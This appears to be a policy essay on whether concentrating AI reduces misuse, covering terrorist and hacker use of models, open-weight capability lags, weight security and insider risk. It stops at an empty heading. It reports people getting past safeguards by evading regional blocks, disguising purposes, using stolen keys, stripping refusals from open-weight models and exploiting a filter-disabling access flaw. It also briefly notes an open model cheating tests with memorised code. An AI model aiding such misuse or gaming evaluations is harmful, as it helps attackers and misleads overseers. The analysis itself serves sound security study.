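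A bombing in Delhi in November 2025 shows how hard it is to tell how much difference AI has made. India's National Investigation Agency reportedly alleges that the main suspect, whom it links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT helped him, but he might have managed with YouTube alone.

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, that terrorist groups are conservative about technology because failure does them so much harm. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it gives the police more chances to notice. Guns and a few kinds of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect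 AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent and to matter most in propaganda and recruitment. They think most groups have little interest in biological weapons, which are difficult to use and might kill the group's own supporters. They make an exception for cults and for people who want society to collapse, since neither has supporters to lose.

Hadley accepts most of this reasoning but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion. If terrorists like tools that are cheap, easy to use and hard to detect, then an open-weight model without safeguards, running on a private computer, suits them very well.

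A second reply is that an account like the one from CSIS, even if it is right about what terrorists do now, can quickly go out of date. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media. Three years later, the group was adopting it in earnest. He expects terrorists to use AI for fairly simple drone attacks, often with open-weight models, because they can tolerate targeting mistakes that an army could not. Fishman discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

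Anthropic has disclosed weapons projects by groups outside recognised governments, the most ambitious of them in northern Yemen. A cell there used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, and worked on longer-range missiles. The Indian Express says the details point to the Houthi movement, which governs territory and has many of the resources of a state. Anthropic blocked many of the cell's requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. The group evidently found AI very useful, but it already had rockets, somewhere to launch them and the expertise to build them, all of which a lone extremist lacks.

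### The example of dynamite and the Kalashnikov

In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin looks at how earlier technologies reached violent groups. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. Between then and 1934, anarchists and revolutionaries used it in 52 countries, and attacks became more frequent as the price fell. After the Second World War, the Kalashnikov rifle spread among insurgents, who began to win more often. Cronin concludes that violent groups tend to take up technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and no longer the most advanced. On that view, terrorists are most likely to get hold of older, cheap AI models rather than the most powerful ones.

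Anyone could buy dynamite, and dynamite factories sprang up around the world. The Kalashnikov began as a tightly controlled military secret under Stalin, but the Soviet government later gave it to allies and proxy forces to gain influence. Soviet control of the rifle lasted only as long as the Soviet leadership wanted it to, and a single government entrusted with AI could likewise choose to share it.

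The reviewer Luigi Lonardo thought Cronin had left unclear how cheaper or more accessible technology leads to more violence. The fall in dynamite's price and the rise in bombings could both have followed from something else, such as the growth of industrial cities. AI also differs from dynamite, which is itself destructive. Someone who learns from a model how to build a bomb must still find the ingredients, assemble them and get past the guards.

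### Hacking

Hackers face fewer such obstacles, because an attack on a computer network consists of commands and code, which a model can write and run.

Government researchers measure this ability on ranges, networks built for testing attacks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack. Hadley reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits security flaws. A model that gets through half or more of a complex attack could save a hacker much skilled work, although a real company may have staff who notice the intruder and shut them out.

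AI gives much less help with some other crimes. In February 2026 the same British institute found that text-only models gave little practical help with fraud, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). The institute tested 14 models on long tasks that imitated the stages of a real crime. Open-weight models without safeguards posed a higher risk than closed models that had them.

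Evidence from real attacks has grown quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it suspected was state-sponsored, in which Claude carried out attacks with considerable autonomy. Anthropic reported that by September 2026 this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Publicly available software now reproduces much of the method.

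One of those individuals was a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. With Claude's help, the activist developed a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in a popular website system, and used it to take control of at least four sites. In another attack, the activist stole about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform. Anthropic says campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

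A criminal whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another intrusion, suspected members of the group went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

In a May 2026 threat report, Google described criminals who were preparing to attack many targets at once through a flaw that the software's makers did not yet know about, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. Google judged with high confidence that AI had helped them write the code for the attack. Finding and exploiting such flaws used to take rare skill, so this is a more serious sign of AI helping hackers than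 AI-written phishing emails are.

None of these cases has a comparison group. Anthropic assesses uplift by how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation, which requires a guess about how the same people would have done without it. That guess is especially hard for ShinyHunters, which was carrying out large thefts before it used Claude. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones. Even so, the evidence of uplift is much stronger for hacking than for biological or conventional terrorism. Investigators have watched AI agents do hacking work that skilled people used to do, and victims have lost data as a result. The best biology experiment found no clear effect on whether novices could complete the work, and no known attack has followed.

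### How the attackers got their AI

In the cases where the model is known, the attackers used a closed service, some of them through stolen access.

| Case | User | How they reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Biological research, disclosed September 2026 | Working scientists | Claude, after getting round regional blocks |
| Delhi bombing, November 2025 | Suspect with alleged al-Qaeda links | ChatGPT |
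| Guided weapons in Yemen | Armed group | Claude, while disguising the purpose |
| Attacks on European parties, spring 2026 | One activist | Claude, through keys stolen from customers |
| Data theft and extortion | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude, partly through keys stolen from victims |
| Investment and romance scams, disclosed July 2026 | Criminal network in Cambodia | ChatGPT |

RUSI finds the same pattern more widely, with most documented criminal use involving closed models. This may reflect only how investigators learn of misuse, so it doesn't necessarily mean that open weights are a minor concern. A company that runs its own model can search its records for signs of crime. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The developer of an open-weight model has no such records for the copies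 that people run on their own computers.

Unequal detection could have a large effect on the statistics. Suppose that attackers carry out 50 operations with closed models and 50 with downloaded open models. If companies detect 40% of the operations with closed models and investigators discover 5% of those with open models, the public will hear of 20 operations with closed models and two or three with open ones. Nearly 90% of the known cases would involve closed models, even though attackers used both kinds equally.

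There are reasons to think that attackers prefer closed models, at least for now. The leading closed models are still more capable than open ones, and criminals go to some trouble to get them. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. However, the thefts of access keys do not prove that hackers wanted Claude for its quality, because a stolen key also lets them use computing that the rightful customer pays for and disguise the attack as that customer's activity.

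Cases discovered without a company's help would be better evidence, because police who seize a suspect's laptop can find a downloaded model as easily as ChatGPT conversations. The Delhi allegation came from a criminal investigation and involved a closed service, but one case cannot establish a pattern. Hadley also points out that prosecutions reveal what attackers were doing months or years earlier, when open-weight models were weaker.

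Models stripped of their tendency to refuse requests are easy to find. In October 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which describes such models, according to CBS News. Anthropic has also seen a military researcher in China use Claude alongside a model that ran on his own institution's network while writing software for targeting air defences. Anthropic knew about the second model only because he had connected it to the software he was building with Claude.

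A ban on open weights would have changed little in the known cases, since none of the attackers in the table needed them. Stricter identity checks on customers might have stopped some of the scientists and the scammers, but would have done less against the activist, who used other people's keys for a month and hid among their ordinary traffic. Anthropic eventually found and banned the users it describes, but this only cut off their access to Claude. By the time Anthropic closed the Yemeni accounts, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

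## How long restrictions on access can hold

Banning an attacker from a company's AI service works only until he can get an equally capable model elsewhere, most easily by downloading one. How long a restriction works therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In most measurements from 2026, that lag is between four and eight months.

### How far open-weight models trail

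Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models in general ability between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. For each day, it calculated the lag by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

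This comparison favours open-weight models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. It also thinks its method may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies with closed models sometimes hold back their best models.

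A model's general ability is only a rough guide to how well it can hack, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested separately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from February.

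The longer figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. A model can also stall in a long attack because it plans badly, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

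In 2025, AISI had measured open-weight models as six to ten months behind closed ones on hacking, so the gap seemed to be closing. Other evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and slightly longer in 2026. In May 2026 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and concluded that Chinese models were losing ground, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from six months earlier overall, and one from four months earlier on hacking.

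By the end of August, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview, a restricted model that had appeared in April, on at least one test. The test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise what an open-weight rival can do.

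Independent testers also found GLM-5.3 strong, though further from the frontier. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks set by the security company Irregular, more than any open-weight model Irregular had tested before. In separate tests on finding flaws, Irregular found that code remembered from training had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. High scores on well-known software may therefore exaggerate the model's skill on unfamiliar software, although Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

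All these measurements compare models' capabilities, but an attacker also cares about which requests a model will refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, and none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. People who download a model's weights can also remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. For a criminal who cannot get past a closed model's refusals, an open-weight model that is six months behind may already be more useful.

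### Why followers catch up

The lag was measured while some leading developers kept their model weights private and others published theirs. It therefore shows how long one company can delay the spread of an ability by keeping its own model closed. The delay could be much longer if every capable developer kept its models closed.

Much can depend on a single developer, as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows. The company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it then published them under an MIT licence, which allows almost unlimited use and modification. Had Z.ai kept the weights, hackers who wanted a downloadable model might have had to use Kimi K3 for some time. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to CAISI, while the leading American models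 averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. China's draft export rule could therefore lengthen the lag more than any American company could by guarding its own models.

But even a developer who wants to keep an ability exclusive has trouble doing so, partly because training a model with that ability takes less computing over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 21 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train the original GPT-4, which scored 126 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released 21 months later, scored 133 after 3.3 trillion trillion operations, less than a sixth as many. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after its release. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing as OpenAI did for GPT-5, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

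Some of that saving may come from distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's expensive training without repeating it. Distillation requires only access to the service, so keeping the weights secret does not prevent it.

Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer has done this. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If distillation explains much of the followers' progress, companies could lengthen the lag by detecting it and closing the accounts involved. They could also withhold particular skills.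 A follower cannot easily learn to write attack code from a service that refuses to write any, which may be one reason Kimi K3 did so much worse on ExploitBench than in general use.

GLM-5.3 suggests that this protection is limited. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model already trained on a huge body of text. Z.ai reports that hacking ability grew faster than it expected during this stage, and that scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. Post-training can include distillation, so the company's account does not rule out copying, but it shows that a follower can gain a dangerous skill quickly without building a new model from scratch.

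Every open release also gives other developers a better place to start. The AI coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder. A criminal group with enough skill could build a hacking model the same way, at far less cost than training one from scratch. Research papers help too, because a developer who reads that a method works doesn't have to repeat the experiments that failed.

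Dispersed training could also make restrictions harder to enforce. Developers usually train a large model in one place, because thousands of chips have to exchange results after every small step, and slow connections would leave them idle. Researchers have devised methods in which each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Training this way still takes a similar number of chips, so it does not bring frontier training within a terrorist group's budget. It would mainly help a government or company avoid detection, since forty sites with 500 chips each attract less attention than one site with 20,000.

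### Chips compared with enriched uranium

Supporters of nonproliferation often compare AI with nuclear weapons, which have been controlled for decades although the basic physics is public. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. The different forms of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a state has to separate them by a tiny difference in mass, typically with thousands of centrifuges in a plant that is expensive to build and hard to hide. Treaties and alliances have also discouraged states from building weapons, but control would have been much harder if uranium were easy to enrich.

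Advanced chips resemble the centrifuges in some respects. Very few companies can make them, a frontier developer needs tens of thousands, and the data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Chips are therefore a chokepoint for anyone who wants to train the most capable model, and a terrorist group is unlikely to get past it.

The comparison between computing power and uranium fails once a model has been trained. Every bomb needs its own supply of uranium, but a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy at almost no cost. The amount of computing needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, whereas physics fixes the amount of uranium that a given bomb design needs.

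Even running a finished model can take hardware that few people own. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill about 320 gigabytes of memory, ten times what a top gaming graphics card holds. A hacker could rent a suitable server, but a watchful cloud company might notice what he was doing. The need for special hardware does not last long either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

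GLM-5.3 also shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. It has far fewer parameters than the two-trillion threshold in China's draft export rule, so the rule would cover it only if officials ranked it among the world's top ten models. Chip controls have a related weakness, because a developer can make large gains by post-training a model it already has.

The most capable closed models can be controlled at training and wherever a company stores the weights. These controls don't stop people from using a comparable model that someone else has published. Unlike enriched uranium, published weights can be copied for free over the internet, so a single release is enough to make them hard to control.

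Running costs are not a great obstacle. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although repetition would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step. In November 2026, the company Vals ran tests and found a similar difference in price and a smaller one in ability. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on simulated company networks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

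### What a few months buy

A delay helps if defenders use it to fix the systems that the next open-weight model will be able to attack. Suppose a new closed model can exploit a kind of flaw that open-weight models cannot, and defenders start repairing the affected systems as soon as the model is released. If they repair half of the remaining systems every *h* months, and open-weight models take *t* months to catch up, defenders will by then have repaired a share of 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*) of the affected systems.

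| Lead over open-weight models | Share repaired with a two-month half-life | Share repaired with a six-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 15% | 5% |
| Four months | 75% | 37% |
| Seven months | 91% | 55% |

The top row corresponds to the extra time that Z.ai gave defenders before it published GLM-5.3. The half-lives are illustrative, and real ones differ greatly between systems such as a browser and a waterworks. Security teams often have to check that a fix won't cause crashes before they install it, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains.

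The result depends only on the ratio of the lead to the half-life, so repairing systems twice as fast helps defenders exactly as much as doubling the lead. With a six-month half-life and a four-month lead, either change would raise the share of systems repaired from 37% to 60%. Faster repair also has the advantage of not depending on the decisions of a developer in another country.

The calculation overstates the protection the lead gives, because it assumes that attackers have to wait for a better model. For many flaws, they already have one that is good enough. According to Axios, most attacks use known flaws that the victims have not yet repaired. A published fix helps attackers find the flaw it repairs, and Anthropic reports that AI has largely removed the need for the scarce expertise that finding it this way once took. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to produce working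 attacks on six releases of Firefox from fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Some attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws within hours. According to Digital Today, Google's M-Trends 2026 report describes attackers exploiting a flaw in the AI development tool Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another tool, Marimo, in under ten hours. Restricting access to the newest models cannot help a company that takes two months to install a fix for such a flaw.

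There are therefore good reasons to think that a lead of a few months is too short to rely on. Even the best case in the table leaves about 88,000 of every million systems open to attack. If owners never repaired a fifth of their systems, the share repaired in that case would fall from 91% to 73%, and no lead could raise it above 80%. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

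The lag is also holding back more serious abilities than before. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described two closed models that broke into a simulated network with strong security controls in every completed run. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in, and it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. If the usual lag holds, people could download a model with this ability in the first half of 2027. It could take longer, because AISI cautions that past lags do not predict how soon open-weight models will match sudden jumps.

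On a more hopeful reading, defenders do not need to repair everything. A criminal who finds nine in ten of his targets protected has to spend more on each success and gives investigators more chances to notice him. As long as closed models stay ahead, defenders who can use them, or who receive warnings from those who can, also get a few months' notice of each new ability, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. An organisation that can repair most of its systems within two months benefits greatly from that notice.

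A lead of a few months is worth much less where protection takes years to build. SaferAI's results suggest that open-weight models are only a few months behind in biology too, but governments cannot develop vaccines or improve the air filtration in public buildings as quickly as developers can update software. If half the remaining work on such defences were completed every five years, a four-month lead would cover about 5% of the work and a seven-month lead about 8%. To protect against biological attacks, a restriction on models would have to last many times longer than the present lag, or governments would have to control something attackers cannot download, such as the laboratory materials they need.

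## How concentration could increase misuse: theft, insiders and shared flaws

Defenders get a few months' lead only if attackers must wait for someone to publish a comparable model, and an attacker who steals the original does not have to wait. Some critics of centralised control go further and argue that keeping powerful AI in few hands increases misuse, because so much then depends on those few never failing.

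Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give two versions of this argument. The first is that restricting who may build models leaves fewer on the market, so more products depend on each one, and an attacker who finds a weakness in a popular model can exploit it in every product that uses it. The second, which they call brittleness, is that a country relying on restriction will be badly prepared if someone leaks a model's weights, if the methods that keep models obedient fail, or if an adversary learns to train its own model. It will also have paid less attention to defences closer to the harm, such as filters for fraudulent email. They conclude that, with limited exceptions, such restrictions worsen the risks of AI in the long run.

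Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by a group of companies, similarly warns American policymakers that closed models can be broken into or misused, and may go wrong without anyone outside the company noticing. It argues that if the country relied on only a few of them, each would be a single point of failure. It also acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

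Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia and Microsoft led the campaign, and wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips, as Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including cloud providers that rent out computers and software firms that build on other people's models. OpenAI and Google also signed, although their leading models are closed, so the signatories do not all have the same interests. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign.

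Neither the essay nor the letter estimates how often breaches would happen or how much damage each would do, and the argument depends on both. Having fewer holders can make breaches rarer and still increase misuse, but only if the remaining breaches do enough extra harm to outweigh those prevented.

### One large target or several small ones

Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, ask whether one Western AGI project would be easier to protect from theft than several. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money than any of the projects it replaced, and would probably get the best official protection because of its closeness to the US government.

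But thieves would also want its model more, and might attack before the project had finished building its defences. A very large project could have more weak points than several smaller ones combined, since some weak points multiply with the number of staff and buildings. The government could also protect several projects well by supplying or requiring strong security. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the overall effect on theft is unclear.

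They think centralisation is more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China. China has both the motive to redouble its efforts and the resources to succeed, whereas better security would shut out many other groups altogether. This part of the argument favours concentration as a way to keep models from terrorists and criminals, unless a state steals a model and then loses it or passes it on.

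A developer can measure its protection against a scale that RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew up after interviewing 32 experts.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
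| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Level 3 matters most for misuse by non-state actors. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on level 5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. She thought a few might have parts of level 4 in place and some were much further behind. This was her personal judgement, since developers do not publish their levels.

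Anthropic designed its current safeguards to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own report. The safeguards are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that attack through a chain of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers.

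One of the ten controls Anthropic lists is a limit on how fast data can leave its network. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them out, which would give the security team time to notice. Another control requires two people to approve access to the weights. The company withheld caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work.

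The company also expects stealing the weights to become more tempting as it checks customers more strictly and makes its models harder to copy through the service, because theft will then be a comparatively easy way to get a model without safeguards. Restrictions on one route can push attackers towards another, as Davidson and Hadshar feared for a single project.

Developers now depend on this security to keep their models from terrorists. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI came to accept that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. They then had to stop extremists from misusing the service and from stealing the weights. Some of the companies were not even claiming to be secure against hacker groups.

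### What outsiders have already obtained

By late 2026, nobody had publicly documented a case of hackers stealing the weights of a leading developer's best closed model. This is only modest evidence that the weights are safe, because a spy agency that stole them would keep quiet and the developer might never find out.

Weights have also leaked without a break-in, after developers gave copies to outsiders. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which the public irreversibly obtained one of the most capable models of its time. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models.

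Thieves have also taken technical information other than the models themselves. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private details of its technology. Thiergart mentions an engineer at Google who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

In the best-known breach of a restricted model, outsiders gained use of the model but not its weights. A handful of people in a private online chat began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's account as summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's earlier practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training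 company Mercor. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Anthropic's risk report describes what may be the same breach. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw to get an access key. The key let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, but they did not take the model's weights. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

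Only one company held Mythos Preview's weights, but it had promised access to about 40 others. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that thousands of people at those companies could probably use the model and that a leak was bound to happen. The LLaMA and Mistral models, too, leaked through people their developers had chosen to trust. These cases are evidence against the assumption that those who control AI are careful. They also suggest that giving fewer people access would have been safer, as supporters of centralisation argue.

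### How much worse one breach would have to be

If ten independent holders each have a 2% yearly risk of a leak, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18%. Suppose that a single well-protected holder has a 5% chance, because it has better guards but attracts more determined thieves. If only the first leak matters, the expected yearly damage is 0.183 × *D*₁₀ with ten holders and 0.05 × *D*₁ with one, where *D*₁₀ and *D*₁ are the damage a leak does in each arrangement. In this example, concentration is worse only if a leak from the single holder does more than about 3.7 times as much damage as a leak from one of the ten.

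| Yearly risk for the sole holder | Break-even damage ratio over one year | Break-even damage ratio over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The ratio falls over ten years because the cumulative chance of a leak cannot exceed 100%, and ten holders approach that limit sooner than one. After a decade, the chance that at least one of the ten has leaked is about 87%. The sole holder's chance, at 5% a year, is about 40% and still has room to rise. Good security delays a breach, but over a long enough period one becomes likely under either arrangement.

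Whether one breach could do 3.7 times the damage of another depends mainly on what thieves would gain and how well defenders had prepared. If ten companies have similar models, a criminal who steals one gets a tool that many defenders have been using for months, whereas few defenders would have tested their systems against a model from a single project far ahead of all others. A single project that pooled the computing power of ten companies might also have a more capable model to steal.

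Suppose defenders with access to similar models have repaired 75% of the systems that a stolen model could attack, while defenders shut out by a monopoly have repaired none. The thief then has four times as many targets under the monopoly, slightly above the one-year break-even. If the monopolist had helped defenders repair half of the systems, the thief would have only twice as many targets as under wider access, and the monopoly would be safer for that year.

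A sole holder can therefore answer much of the criticism by sharing the defensive benefits of its model. Anthropic tried to do this with Mythos Preview, which Mozilla, for example, used to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Sharing the model reduced the damage a breach would do, but it also made a breach more likely because the model could leak from more people. It is unclear from the calculation which effect was larger, because nobody has measured either.

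### People on the inside

An employee with permission to use the weights does not need to break through the security around them. RAND described insiders as one of the biggest risks at level 2, but did not include them among the attackers that level should stop. At level 3, it recommends giving fewer people access and making them work through software that prevents them from copying the model.

Suppose 1,000 people can copy a model's weights, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of betraying the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. If the project cuts the number of people with access to 50, the chance falls to 0.5%. Keeping all 1,000 but requiring two people to approve every copy reduces the risk by about as much, even if any two traitors would always find each other. These rates are invented, but they show that the number of people with access matters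 more than the number of organisations. Merging ten companies into one does not reduce the risk from insiders if the new project gives all their employees the same access.

Two-person approval fails if one person can overrule the system. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's security level 4. No leading developer claims to have achieved this much protection. A disloyal chief executive could leak a file, and sole control of powerful AI might also help him seize political power.

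Insiders can also leak knowledge that limits on copying won't protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal some of the techniques that improve AI systems. Such knowledge would be most useful to a rival developer. A terrorist group would still need the computing power to use it.

Contractors make the boundary between insiders and outsiders hard to draw. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people employed and vetted by outside firms, not by Anthropic, used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these firms. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the records that would have shown dangerous requests. Anthropic later searched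 the conversations and found no clear misuse.

That setting was strictly a single point of failure, because one mistake disabled both the protection and the means of noticing that it was off. The mistake left one company's models exposed for eleven months. Ten companies would have had ten chances to make such a mistake, but a malicious contractor could have exploited another company's mistake only if he knew about it.

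The anthrax letters of 2001 are the most frequently cited case of an insider turning a controlled technology into a weapon. The letters, sent to politicians and news organisations in the United States, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent them on his own. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines and looked after a flask of spores that the FBI identified as the source. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

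The evidence against Ivins is disputed. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the FBI's science in 2011 and found that no one could definitively identify the source of the spores from the scientific evidence alone. If Ivins was innocent, the case does not show that a trusted biodefence scientist became a terrorist. It would still suggest that the spores came from a laboratory, because they belonged to the Ames strain, which researchers had used for years.

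According to the FBI, the government's biodefence work gave an attacker both the material and the training he needed. Critics of centralised AI can cite this as a warning about any elite group of defenders, though it shows the danger of trusted experts more clearly than any danger in having few of them. Other laboratories also held the Ames strain, and more than 100 people may have had access to the flask. There would have been fewer potential attackers if fewer people had been able to use it.

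### When many products share one flaw

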